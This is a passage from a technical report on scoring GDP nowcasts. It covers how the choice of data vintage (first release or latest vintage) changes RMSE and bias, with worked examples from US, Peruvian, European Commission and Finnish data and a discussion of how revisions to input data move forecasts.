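The latest vintage is the most complete measure of what happened and the easiest to download. It suits someone who wants to know how well a model tracked the economy itself. But it can penalise forecasters for decisions that statisticians made years later. Croushore gave an example in 2008, when BEA was considering counting research and development as investment from 2013. The change was likely to raise GDP, but no sensible forecaster would have raised a 2008 forecast because of it. The score also changes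 with every annual update, so two people who evaluate the same nowcasts a year apart will get different results. Croushore thinks most evaluations use the latest vintage for convenience, and that forecasters should usually be judged on an early release or the last vintage before a benchmark revision.

The first release is the best main outcome for scoring a nowcast meant to predict the next GDP release. A later, more fully revised figure is a useful second outcome because it shows whether the model also tracked the economy as statisticians later measured it. The Finnish evaluation described below uses two vintages in this way.

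### The effect of a revision on RMSE

Let n be the nowcast, F the first release and L the later figure that the tester might use instead. The revision is r = L − F, and the error against the first release is e(first) = F − n. The error against the later figure is then

e(final) = L − n = e(first) + r.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the square of the RMSE. Squaring both sides and averaging over all quarters, with E[·] for the average, gives

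MSE(final) = MSE(first) + E[r²] + 2E[e(first)·r].

The term E[r²] always raises the MSE. The last term can raise or lower it, depending on whether revisions tend to move the figure away from the nowcast or towards it.

GDPNow's error for 2026Q3 was 0.1 point against the first release, and the November revision increased it by 0.9 point. The squared error therefore rose from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.00.

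The mean error (ME) against the final release equals the ME against the first release plus the average revision. Revisions that average zero therefore leave the ME unchanged, however large they are, but they can still change the RMSE a great deal.

### News and noise

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, describe two extreme kinds of revision. In one, the early figure is an efficient forecast of the later one. It already reflects everything known at the time, so the revision contains only new information. In the other, the early figure is the later one plus a measurement error, which the revision removes.

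- News: L = F + r, where r is uncorrelated with F and with everything else known when F came out.
- Noise: F = L + u, where the measurement error u is uncorrelated with L. The revision is r = −u.

Whether a revision is news or noise depends on how the statistical office handles incomplete data. Croushore gives the example of an office whose partial survey results show GDP growth of 1.2%, while employment growth and recent productivity growth together point to 2.5% and income data point to 0.8%. If the office publishes 1.2%, later surveys will remove sampling error from the figure, and the revision will be noise. If past data show that the average of the three, 1.5%, best predicts the final figure, the office can publish that instead, and the revision will be news.

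Suppose that revisions average zero and have variance σ². Under news, the revision is uncorrelated with F and also with the nowcast, as long as the nowcaster used only data available by the first release. The last term of the formula is then zero, and

MSE(final) = MSE(first) + σ².

Under noise, e(first) contains the measurement error u. If the nowcast has nothing to do with u, the average of e(first)·r is −σ², and

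MSE(final) = MSE(first) + σ² − 2σ² = MSE(first) − σ².

Scoring a nowcast against the final figure instead of the first release raises the MSE by the variance of the revisions if they are pure news, and lowers it by the same amount if they are pure noise. The MSE falls under noise because part of the nowcast's error against the first release was the statistical office's measurement error.

Nowcasts often contain some of that error. For example, a model that uses the same incomplete retail survey as the statistical office will partly reproduce the survey's sampling error. If the nowcast contains a share λ of the noise, the change in MSE is (2λ − 1)σ². The table shows the effect for an RMSE of 1.0 against the first release and a revision standard deviation of 0.6.

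| Kind of revision | 2E[e(first)·r] | MSE against final figure | RMSE against final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0 | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| Noise, not shared by the nowcast | −0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Noise, half shared (λ = 0.5) | −0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise, fully shared (λ = 1) | 0 | 1.36 | 1.17 |

A model that reproduces all of the noise gets the same score as it would if the revisions were news. This matters for models such as GDPNow, which use many of the same monthly sources as the statistical office.

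MAE has no such exact formula. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, MAE changes in proportion to RMSE, so an MAE of 0.80 against the first release would become 0.93 if the revisions are news and 0.64 if they remove unshared noise.

The US figures given earlier rule out the case in which revisions are pure noise that GDPNow did not share. GDPNow's RMSE of 1.17 against the first release corresponds to an MSE of 1.37. Revisions from the advance estimate to the latest vintage had a standard deviation of 1.56, or a variance of 2.43. Under pure noise, GDPNow's MSE against the latest vintage would be 1.37 − 2.43 = −1.06, but an MSE cannot be negative. Under pure news, its RMSE against the latest vintage would be about 1.95. The two figures cover different periods, so 1.95 is only a rough estimate, but the negative MSE is too far below zero to be due to rounding.

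The formula for news does not hold in a pseudo-real-time replay. Today's data already include some of the information that caused the revision, so nowcasts made with them are correlated with r. This usually makes the score against the latest vintage better than it would have been with the data available at the time.

### Tests on US data

News revisions are uncorrelated with the early figure but correlated with the later one, and noise revisions show the reverse pattern. When revisions are news, the early figure is an efficient forecast of the later one. Efficient forecasts vary less than what they predict, so measured growth becomes more variable with each release, whereas it becomes less variable when revisions are noise.

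Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to US gross national product from 1975Q4 to 1982Q4. They compared five estimates of each quarter, from an internal one that BEA made 15 days before the quarter ended to the figure available in February 1985. Revisions to real growth were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter and the final one. When the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2%. *The Nature of GNP Revisions* (1987), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives an average absolute revision of 1.6 points for 1974 to 1984, when growth averaged 2.9%.

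The revisions nevertheless behaved like news. They were uncorrelated with the earlier estimates and in most cases correlated with the later ones, and the growth estimates became more variable with each release. Interest rates and stock returns did not help to predict the revisions either. The exception was a small revision between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which was partly predictable and tended to be upward.

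With 29 quarters, the tests would often miss a true correlation of 0.3, and Mankiw and Shapiro warn against making too much of their results. They also used series that BEA had recalculated on a consistent basis, which removed changes of definition. Their finding therefore covers revisions caused by better data, but not every difference between a first release and the latest vintage.

Later research was less favourable to the statistical office. In *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved* (2008), Boragan Aruoba tested many US series. According to Croushore, many first releases were biased and did not use all the available information, and Aruoba could predict revisions to many variables in real time. Other researchers found predictable GDP revisions in Japan and the United Kingdom.

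These results do not flatly contradict Mankiw and Shapiro's, because Aruoba examined many variables and a statistical office can be more efficient with some series than with others. Croushore also points out that a bias seen in hindsight may come from a redefinition that nobody could have predicted. For US GDP, news better describes the revisions caused by new source data, so we should expect RMSE to rise when the outcome changes from the first release to a later one.

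### Predictable revisions in Peru

Peru's statistical office publishes a monthly GDP figure about two months after the month ends. It keeps no archive of old figures, so Cruz, Winkelried and Torres (2026), in *Nowcasting GDP using data revisions in an emerging economy*, rebuilt the vintages for 2000 to 2024 from the central bank's weekly reports. They scanned the reports from before 2013, which existed only on paper, and corrected the results by hand. They treated the twelfth release of each month's figure as final and measured growth over the same month of the previous year.

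The first release was on average 0.29 percentage points below the twelfth and final release, and the fifth was still 0.08 points below it. A nowcast with no bias against the first release would therefore have a mean error of 0.29 points against the twelfth.

The direction of later revisions was also partly predictable. For every point the office added in the third release, it subtracted about two thirds of a point in the fourth. Cruz and colleagues attribute this mainly to benchmarking, which adjusts monthly figures to match more reliable quarterly totals.

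The Peruvian revisions were neither pure news nor pure noise. Higher first releases were followed by larger upward revisions, whereas news revisions are unpredictable by definition and noise would cause high first releases to be revised down on average.

Cruz and colleagues used these patterns to adjust each release. They predicted its remaining error from the release, the latest revision to that month, the corresponding revision to the month before, and earlier values of all three. They then added the predicted error to the published figure.

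| Release | RMSE of adjusted figure / RMSE of official figure |
|---|---|
| First | 0.858 |
| Second | 0.864 |
| Third | 0.846 |
| Fourth | 0.936 |
| Eighth | 0.998 |

The adjustment lowered the RMSE by about 15% for the first three releases, and these gains were statistically significant. By the eighth release there was almost nothing left to predict. The adjustment appears to have been estimated on the same 239 months used to score it, so the gain in real time would probably be smaller.

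The result means that the best nowcast of the first release can differ from the best nowcast of the final figure. In Peru, a nowcaster who cares about the final figure should predict a higher number than the one the office is about to publish.

### European Commission forecasts

Heinisch (2024), in *Step by Step*, compared the European Commission's quarterly GDP forecasts with early figures and with the data of March 2024. The Commission had published these forecasts at the time, so only the outcome changed between the two comparisons. The table covers the Commission's nowcasts for quarters up to the end of 2019. Heinisch defines error as forecast minus outcome, so the table reverses the signs to match the definition above. Growth rates are quarter-on-quarter and not annualized.

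| | ME, early figure | ME, March 2024 figure | Average revision | Average absolute revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Germany | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| France | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Italy | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Belgium | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Luxembourg | 0.12 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.96 |

The mean errors changed little in most of the larger economies, as expected from the formula for the mean error, since the revisions averaged close to zero. Heinisch concludes that the choice of outcome does not alter the overall assessment of the forecasts. The change in the mean error does not match the average revision exactly, and in Luxembourg it has the opposite sign. The revisions cover all 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, while the Commission published nowcasts for at most 57 quarters.

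The result is weaker evidence for other scores. The mean German revision was 0.06 point, but the mean absolute revision was 0.37 point, and the RMSE depends on the size of the revisions. Heinisch found that the absolute errors rose slightly against the March 2024 data. The Commission's advantage over a simple forecast of average past growth also shrank in many countries. In Spain, its relative RMSE rose from 0.34 to 0.54. But in Luxembourg, its relative RMSE fell from 1.14 against the early figures to 0.94 against the later ones, so it went from doing worse than the simple forecast to doing better.

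Bias can also change more in smaller economies. Lithuania's mean error rose by 0.36 point and Latvia's fell by 0.33. These are large changes for quarterly rates, though each is based on only about 30 nowcasts.

The comparison may understate the effect of revisions because most of Heinisch's early figures are Eurostat's second estimates, published about 65 days after the quarter, rather than first releases. For many countries, Heinisch took the figures from the Commission's forecast reports. In some years these reports appeared only twice, so the figures for some quarters had already been revised again.

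### A bias correction scored against two outcomes

The choice of outcome hardly affected bias in the Commission's case, but it had a very large effect for US corporate profits as a share of GDP, the series in Croushore's 2025 paper. The forecasts come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and each is for the quarter when the survey took place. The share ranged from about 4% to 12% between 1971 and 2023.

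| Outcome | Mean error, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Third release | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| First annual revision | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Last vintage before a benchmark revision | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Latest vintage | 1.21 | 0.06 |

The forecasts had no significant bias when scored against the third release, but they were too low by 1.2 points on average when scored against the latest vintage. That bias would be a serious failure if forecasters could have known about it. Leaving out the pandemic hardly changed the results.

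Croushore then tested whether a researcher could have used past errors to improve the forecasts. In each quarter, the researcher calculates the average error over the previous five or ten years and adds it to the new forecast. The test requires a choice of outcome both for calculating the past errors and for scoring the corrected forecasts. The table gives the RMSE of the corrected forecasts relative to that of the original ones.

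| Outcome used to estimate the bias | Outcome used for scoring | Five-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data at the time | Third release | 1.390 | 1.333 |
| Pre-benchmark vintage | Third release | 1.227 | 1.168 |
| Third release | Third release | 1.048 | 1.033 |
| Latest data at the time | Latest vintage | 1.018 | 0.934 |
| Pre-benchmark vintage | Latest vintage | 0.996 | 0.977 |

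No version of the bias correction improved the forecasts when Croushore scored them against the third release. Correcting only when a statistical test found bias, or by half the estimated amount, reduced the damage. Against the latest vintage, the correction lowered the RMSE by up to 7%, and both improvements with a ten-year window were statistically significant.

The results in the top row are probably poor because the bias is estimated from one kind of release and the forecast is scored against another. The researcher estimates the bias from revised figures, which are higher, and raises the forecast to correct for it. Croushore then scores the corrected forecast against a figure that BEA has not yet revised, so the forecast is too high. When both steps used the third release, the loss fell from 33–39% to 3–5%. A nowcaster who corrects for bias should therefore measure past errors against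 the same kind of release used for scoring.

Even the gain against the latest vintage is small compared with the apparent bias. The mean errors and standard errors imply an RMSE of roughly 1.5 points, and removing all the bias would have reduced it by about 40%, to about 0.9. The best real-time correction reduced it by 7%. Most of the bias presumably came from revisions that BEA had not yet made when the researcher would have needed them. Croushore suggests that early profits data may not be efficient forecasts of later data, which would explain why some improvement was possible, but he leaves this for future research.

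### The missing advance estimate for 2025Q3

All the candidates depend on the usual releases being published. After the shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA published two estimates for the third quarter instead of three, according to its notice (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2025). The "initial" estimate of 23 December replaced the advance and second estimates, and the "updated" estimate of 22 January 2026 replaced the third.

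The Bureau of Economic Analysis initially estimated GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.3%. *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) revised the figure to 4.4%. CME Group reported a market consensus of 3.2% before the December release, so the consensus missed by 1.1 or 1.2 points, depending on which estimate counts as the outcome. The choice of release makes little difference to the error in this quarter, but rules that normally select the same release select different ones here.

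| Rule for choosing the outcome | Growth in 2025Q3, % |
|---|---|
| Advance estimate | none |
| Figure available 30 days after the quarter | none |
| First figure published | 4.3 |
| Figure available 90 days after the quarter | 4.3 |
| Third estimate or its official replacement | 4.4 |

The most sensible choice for the first release is 4.3%, because it was the first official figure published. Dropping the quarter would discard a valid observation. But the 4.3% is more mature than an ordinary advance estimate, since it also stands in for the second estimate. If revisions are news, this makes it harder to predict. Revisions from the advance to the second estimate have a standard deviation of 0.59 point, so the expected squared error would be about 0.35 higher than against an advance estimate.

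On the other hand, nowcasters had 84 days after the end of 2025Q3 instead of about 30, so they could use data that normally arrive too late. The final nowcast for that quarter is therefore not quite comparable with those for other quarters. This hardly matters over 60 quarters, because an extra 0.35 in one squared error adds only 0.006 to the MSE.

Automated scoring is a bigger risk because a program can pick the wrong release. The Philadelphia Fed's quarterly snapshot for November 2025 could not contain a figure for 2025Q3. A program that uses the first available snapshot would take the 4.4% from February 2026 and mislabel it as a first release. A program that looks for a third published figure might take one from the annual update of September 2026, which reopened the quarter to revision. Testers should check such quarters by hand and say which figure they used.

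Croushore notes that an earlier shutdown delayed the first release for 1995Q4, the only quarter in his data from 1965 to early 2024 for which this happened. BEA switched to chain weighting that same winter. Forecasters were still predicting growth at fixed prices, because BEA had not yet published the history of GDP on the new basis. Their forecasts for that quarter have no exact outcome in any vintage, because BEA never published a fixed-price figure for it as its official measure of growth.

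## A worked case: Finnish output scored by four measures

Fornaro and Luomaranta (2018), in *Nowcasting Finnish Real Economic Activity*, scored the same nowcasts by mean error (ME), MAE, RMSE and maximum error (MaxE), against the first release and then against the latest vintage. They nowcast year-on-year growth in the Trend Indicator of Output, a monthly measure of Finnish output, 16 days after the end of the month. At the time, Statistics Finland, the national statistical office, published the indicator 45 days after the end of the month.

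### The firms and the models

Each month Statistics Finland asks roughly 2,000 companies for their sales figures. These companies account for about 70% of total turnover. The deadline is the 15th of the following month, and some firms miss it. Fornaro and Luomaranta used data from the firms that had replied by the 16th, about 800 on average. Statistics Finland records the date of each reply, so the researchers could reconstruct which sales figures were available on a past date. They tried to fill gaps in a firm's earlier history from value-added tax records.

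Ordinary least squares cannot estimate an equation with 800 predictors from the roughly six years of monthly data available at the start. Fornaro and Luomaranta therefore ran more than 150 models designed for large data sets. Some compress the sales figures into a few common factors, some shrink most coefficients towards zero, and some average many decision trees. The researchers re-estimated the models every month on an expanding sample and produced 73 nowcasts, for March 2012 to March 2018.

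They also took the unweighted average of the 20 models whose mean errors were closest to zero, and called it the combination. They selected models by mean error because a statistical office highly values unbiased early estimates. The benchmark was an ARIMA model, which uses only the indicator's own past values.

Fornaro and Luomaranta call this a pseudo-real-time analysis, but by this report's definitions it is a real-time evaluation. They estimated the models on the vintage of the indicator available at each date, and used sales figures without the corrections for mergers that the office makes later. The nowcasts start in March 2012 because no earlier vintages of the indicator are available.

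### Scores against the first release

The first four rows show the best of the individual models on each score. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | ME | MAE | RMSE | MaxE | MaxE / RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ME | 0.00 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Lowest RMSE | −0.06 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Lowest MAE | 0.04 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Lowest MaxE | 0.03 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
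| Combination | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 2.65 | 2.8 |
| ARIMA | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

A different model has the lowest RMSE, MAE and MaxE. The three models have almost identical MAEs, at 0.81 or 0.82, and their RMSEs differ by 7%, but their MaxEs range from 2.5 to 4.3 points. Choosing the model with the lowest MAE would have reduced the mean absolute error by 0.01 point but led to one error of 4.3 points.

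For 73 normally distributed errors, MaxE/RMSE should lie between about 2.1 and 3.4 in 90% of samples. Only the lowest-MAE model, at 3.9, is outside this range. Its MAE/RMSE is 0.74, while the other five models are close to the 0.80 expected for normal errors. One month accounts for about 21% of its total squared error. If we drop the worst month from both this model and the lowest-RMSE model, each has an RMSE of 0.98, so their RMSE ranking depends on one observation.

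The model with the lowest ME has the highest MAE and RMSE of the four winners, and its ME is low because its large errors happened to cancel out.

The combination has a lower MAE and RMSE than any single model, because averaging offsets errors that the models do not share. Its RMSE is 35% below the ARIMA benchmark's. Only one model has a smaller maximum error, by 0.15 point. Fornaro and Luomaranta use the combination for the rest of the study, though they note that it made one fairly large error, in April 2017.

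### Scores against the latest vintage

Fornaro and Luomaranta then scored the same nowcasts against the latest vintage, still estimating the models on the original vintages. They also scored the official first release as if it were a nowcast of the revised figure.

| Scored against the latest vintage | ME | MAE | RMSE | MaxE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination, after 16 days | −0.01 | 1.12 | 1.38 | 3.26 |
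| Official first release, after 45 days | −0.004 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 3.27 |

The combination's RMSE rose from 0.95 to 1.38 with the change of outcome. The official figure's RMSE was 1.14, only 17% lower, even though it came out 29 days later and used more complete data.

The first release's RMSE is also the root mean squared revision, so we can apply the decomposition of the MSE from the discussion of outcomes. If revisions had been pure news, the combination's RMSE against the latest vintage would have been √(0.95² + 1.14²), or about 1.48. The observed 1.38 implies a correlation of about −0.14 between the nowcast's error and the later revision. Rounding in the figures can move this estimate only between about −0.12 and −0.15, but sampling error is larger. With 73 independent months, the standard error is about 0.12, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

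Noise revisions would also give an RMSE of 1.38 if the nowcast shared about 89% of the noise. A large share is plausible because the official indicator, like the nowcast, relies on company turnover. We cannot distinguish between the explanations from the two scores alone.

### June 2017

Fornaro and Luomaranta give the first release for June 2017 as −0.02% and the revised figure as 3.25%. The difference of 3.27 percentage points equals the first release's MaxE in the table above.

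In June, output adjusted for working days was 0.5% lower than a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Output of the national economy made a downturn in June* (2017). The study probably used a differently adjusted series. A month later, Statistics Finland revised the June figure to 3.3% growth and attributed the revision to benchmarking against the quarterly national accounts (*Trend Indicator of Output 2017, July*, 2017). It also raised growth for April from 2.9% to 4.2% and for May from 2.8% to 4.2%, so average growth over the three months rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. In October it lowered the June figure to 3.1% (*Trend Indicator of Output 2017, August*, 2017).

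The combination's June nowcast was much closer to the revised figure than the official release had been, but it was still too low. The combination's largest error against any first release was 2.65 points, so the June nowcast was at most about 2.6%, at least 0.6 point below the revised figure.

If the nowcast was 2.0%, its error against the first release would be −2.0 points, one of the worst in the record, even though it described the economy better than the official figure did. The revision of +3.27 points would have the opposite sign to the error, and this month alone would account for about 60% of the negative link calculated above. One unusual quarter may therefore explain most of the gap between 1.48 and 1.38.

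The near tie in MaxE, 3.26 against 3.27, is a coincidence, because the official figure's worst month was June 2017 and the nowcast's must have been a different one. MAE and RMSE are better evidence than this near tie, which Fornaro and Luomaranta cite in the nowcast's favour, and the official release does better on both.

### Truck traffic and a biased first release

Fornaro and Luomaranta repeated the exercise with counts of trucks passing about 500 automatic measuring points on Finnish roads. They again averaged the predictions of many models, after dropping models with large mean errors. The truck counts began in 2010, and the nowcasts cover January 2014 to September 2017.

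| Truck-traffic combination | ME | MAE | RMSE | MaxE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first release | −0.15 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| Against the latest vintage | −0.73 | 1.24 | 1.48 | 3.02 |

Changing the outcome moved the mean error from −0.15 to −0.73. The extra bias accounts for about 70% of the rise in MSE. Fornaro and Luomaranta describe this bias as the main problem with traffic data, but add that later benchmarking may have caused part of the error.

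The revisions explain nearly all of it. From May 2014 to summer 2017, Statistics Finland revised year-on-year growth up by 0.6 point on average, and the truck nowcast's mean error moved by 0.58.

This match also shows which sign convention the study uses. The study does not define its errors, but upward revisions can lower the mean error only if the error is nowcast minus outcome, the reverse of the definition used here. The negative values in these tables therefore mean that the nowcasts were too low.

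The first release's ME of −0.004 shows that the average revision from 2012 to 2018 was almost exactly zero. If revisions averaged 0.6 point after May 2014, those for the preceding two years must have averaged about −1 point. A test covering only one of these periods would have found a clear bias in the official figures, and its sign would have depended on the period.

A later version of the study, which Luomaranta wrote with Fornaro and included in *Essays in Firm Dynamics, Ownership and Aggregate Effects* (2019), supports this reading. It uses truck counts from the Helsinki region only and covers March 2012 to December 2018. Over this longer period, the truck nowcast's mean error was −0.07 against the first release and −0.09 against the latest vintage.

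### Quarterly GDP

Fornaro and Luomaranta also nowcast year-on-year GDP growth by averaging three monthly growth rates. In the second month of the quarter, they used a nowcast for the first month and ARIMA forecasts for the other two. In the third month, they used one official figure, one nowcast and one forecast. Sixteen days after the quarter ended, they had official figures for the first two months and used a nowcast only for the third.

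The outcome is the GDP figure published 60 days after the quarter. There are 24 quarters for firm sales and 15 for truck traffic.

| Data and date of nowcast | ME | MAE | RMSE | MaxE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sales, second month | −0.04 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| Firm sales, third month | −0.03 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 2.1 |
| Firm sales, 16 days after | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Truck traffic, second month | −1.15 | 1.18 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
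| Truck traffic, third month | −0.41 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 3.03 |
| Truck traffic, 16 days after | −0.32 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.16 |
| ARIMA on GDP alone | 0.16 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.4 |

In the second month, the firm-sales nowcast beat the ARIMA benchmark only on ME. The truck nowcast was worse. Its MAE (1.18) was barely larger than the absolute value of its mean error (1.15), so nearly all its misses must have been in the same direction. Between the second and third months, its MAE and RMSE fell but its MaxE rose from 2.52 to 3.03, so a tester looking only at MaxE would conclude that more data had made the nowcast worse.

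The nowcasts made after the quarter ended had an RMSE of 0.65 with either data source, mainly because two thirds of the input was already official data. An RMSE of 0.95 for one month adds only about 0.32 to the error of a three-month average, so most of the remaining error must come from differences between the monthly indicator and GDP. The later version is consistent with this, as Luomaranta gives an RMSE of 0.63 for the firm-sales nowcast and 0.64 for Statistics Finland's flash estimate, which used official figures for all three months and appeared 29 days later.

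A conference version of the study, in *Special Topic Session (STS)* (2019), has different RMSEs for the same two estimates, 0.99 and 0.92, although its monthly scores match those in the thesis. Neither version explains the difference, so the GDP results are less secure than the monthly ones.

### Nine more months

The thesis reports 130 models instead of more than 150 and adds the indicator's last twelve values to the predictors.

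| Firm-sales nowcasts of monthly output | To March 2018 | To December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest MAE of any model | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Lowest RMSE of any model | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Lowest MaxE of any model | 2.5 | 2.17 |
| Combination against first release: RMSE | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Combination against first release: MaxE | 2.65 | 2.52 |
| Combination against latest vintage: RMSE | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Combination against latest vintage: MaxE | 3.26 | 4.19 |
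| First release against latest vintage: RMSE | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| First release against latest vintage: MaxE | 3.27 | 3.64 |

In this version, a single model now has the lowest MAE, RMSE and MaxE, so these scores no longer conflict. The model uses boosting to add up many simple equations. But its mean error is −0.25, so Fornaro and Luomaranta still preferred the combination, which has a mean error of −0.01 and an RMSE only 0.01 higher.

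The tie in MaxE against the latest vintage disappeared too, and the official release's MaxE is now lower by more than half a point. Measured against the first release, the combination's RMSE hardly changed. Repeating the news calculation gives a predicted RMSE of 1.54 against the latest vintage, compared with 1.50 observed, so the correlation between the nowcast's errors and the revisions shrinks to about −0.05, which is practically zero.

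### Selection and missing crises

Fornaro and Luomaranta picked the models for the combination by their mean errors over the same months on which they scored it, as Luomaranta states. The combination's mean error is therefore close to zero by construction and does not show that future nowcasts would be unbiased. Its MAE and RMSE are less affected, because the selection did not use them. The individual winners' scores are more flattering, since each is the best of well over a hundred models. Fornaro and Luomaranta also tried choosing the models afresh each month from past errors alone. They say this did not change the results substantially, but they do not print the new results.

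The sample includes a mild fall in Finnish GDP in 2012 and 2013, but no crisis like that of 2009, when GDP fell by about 6.5%. It covers only one small country, whose statistical office holds dated sales reports from individual firms. Other offices collect similar data, but outside forecasters generally cannot use them.

From April 2020 to June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Statistics Finland published nowcasts from a related model based on truck traffic and a survey of economic sentiment. Lindroos, Luomaranta and Fornaro (2021), in *Nowcasting Finnish real economic activity using traffic loop data*, report that the office had compared models by RMSE, ME, MAE and MaxE over 2006 to 2019 and selected a single random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

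For 2020, the live nowcasts had an MAE of 1.7 points against the first release and a MaxE of 3.9, and they got the direction of output right every month. In 2021 the MAE was 5.5. The model predicted small declines for April and May 2021, when output grew by 6.4% and 9.0%, so its largest error exceeded 9 points. Over the whole live record the MAE was 3.1, compared with about 1 in the 2018 replay. We cannot attribute the whole difference to the pandemic, because the model and some of the data had also changed. Including the 2009 crisis in the selection period did not prevent the large errors in 2021.

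The firm-sales nowcast lasted longer. Statistics Finland published it as an experimental statistic, and *Difference between Trend Indicator of Output and Experimental Early Estimate* (2025) lists the early estimates, first releases and errors for March 2012 to November 2024. According to a notice about the office's *Trend indicator of output*, the official indicator now appears after about 30 days, and the office estimates its latest month with the methods of the early estimate. Scoring a firm-sales nowcast against today's first release would therefore compare it with a figure that is partly a nowcast of the same kind. Such figures can still change a great deal. *Trend indicator of output 2025, August* (2025) revised growth for July 2025 from 0.0% to −2.7% within a month.

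## Revisions in the data a model is fed

Revisions change a nowcast's inputs as well as the figure it is scored against. When Statistics Finland revised output growth for July 2025 from 0.0% to −2.7%, it changed the figure used to score July nowcasts and an input to many models' August nowcasts. A model that predicts growth at half the previous month's rate would have lowered its August nowcast by 1.35 percentage points.

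Croushore distinguishes three ways in which data revisions change a forecast. A revision changes the numbers that go into the forecasting equation. It also changes the equation's coefficients, which the forecaster estimates from past data. Finally, it can change the equation itself, for example the number of past quarters it includes.

### The two-lag formula

Stark and Croushore isolate the effect of the input numbers with an equation that predicts growth from the two previous quarters, assuming that the forecaster knows the coefficients. With the data of vintage v, the nowcast for quarter t is

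N(t,v) = μ + φ₁ × y(t−1,v) + φ₂ × y(t−2,v).

Here μ is a constant, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the weights on the last quarter and the one before it. A later vintage w gives the same equation with w in place of v. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

N(t,w) − N(t,v) = φ₁ × [y(t−1,w) − y(t−1,v)] + φ₂ × [y(t−2,w) − y(t−2,v)].

Each bracket is the revision to one past quarter, so the nowcast changes by the sum of each coefficient times the revision to its lag. The formula does not include the outcome for quarter t, so the change is the same whichever release the tester uses for scoring.

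BEA's annual update of September 2026 raised growth by 0.7 point for 2026Q2 and by 0.4 point for 2026Q1. The table shows how revisions of that size change the next quarter's nowcast for two invented series. One series is persistent, meaning that a high quarter tends to follow a high quarter, and the other is nearly random.

| Series | φ₁ | φ₂ | Effect of the 0.7 revision | Effect of the 0.4 revision | Change in nowcast |
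|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Nearly random | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The same revisions move the persistent series' nowcast six times as far. The effect also depends on the revisions' signs. New seasonal factors often shift growth from one quarter to a neighbouring one. If BEA had raised second-quarter growth by 0.7 point and lowered first-quarter growth by the same amount, the persistent nowcast would have risen by only 0.21 point. Stark and Croushore add that when revisions to neighbouring quarters tend to be in the same direction, they can have a noticeable effect even when the coefficients are small.

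A benchmark revision that shifts the whole history changes the nowcast even when the series is nearly random. Suppose the revision adds c to growth in every quarter and the forecaster re-estimates the equation. The two weights, φ₁ and φ₂, stay the same, so the lag terms add c × (φ₁ + φ₂) to the nowcast. The constant rises by c × (1 − φ₁ − φ₂), so in total the nowcast rises by c, whatever the weights. In Croushore's table of five-year averages, US output growth from the end of 1949 to the end of 1994 is about a third of a percentage point higher in the 2001 vintage than in the 1995 vintage. Nowcasts from a model fitted to that whole period would have risen by roughly as much.

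In 1969 the economist Rosanne Cole separated the effect of the inputs from the effect of the coefficients. She took a model estimated on preliminary data and replaced its preliminary inputs with revised ones. The resulting change in the forecast came from the inputs. She then put the same revised data into a model estimated on revised data, and the further change came from the coefficients. In her equation for US consumption, data errors distorted the coefficients by 7% to 25%, depending on the estimation method. Croushore also cites a study of a four-equation model of the Italian economy in which the distortion was below 1%, so the size of the effect varies widely between studies.

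### The repeated-forecast experiment

Stark and Croushore used real data to measure the combined effect, forecasting the same quarter from many different vintages. For 1975Q4, they took each of the 96 vintages published between then and August 1999 and deleted everything after 1975Q3. To each vintage, they fitted an equation that predicts output growth from its own past values, with a sample that always began in 1947. They chose the number of lags for each vintage with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients.

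The 96 forecasts for 1975Q4 ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%. They all used the same type of model and the same sample dates, so the 5.8-point difference came from the data vintage. This quarter was extreme because it fell in the years when changes of base year interacted with the oil price. The forecasts for 1970Q1 ranged only from 1.13% to 2.87%, even though there were 119 vintages.

Stark and Croushore did this for every quarter from late 1965 to early 1999 and divided the range of the forecasts by the range of the growth rates published for the same quarter. A ratio of 1 means the forecast varied as much between vintages as the outcome did. They repeated the exercise with the Schwarz criterion (SIC), which penalises extra lags more heavily.

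| Forecast range / range of published outcomes | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, AIC | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Median, AIC | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Middle half of quarters, AIC | 0.33 to 0.81 | 0.42 to 1.10 |
| Mean, SIC | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Median, SIC | 0.40 | 0.60 |

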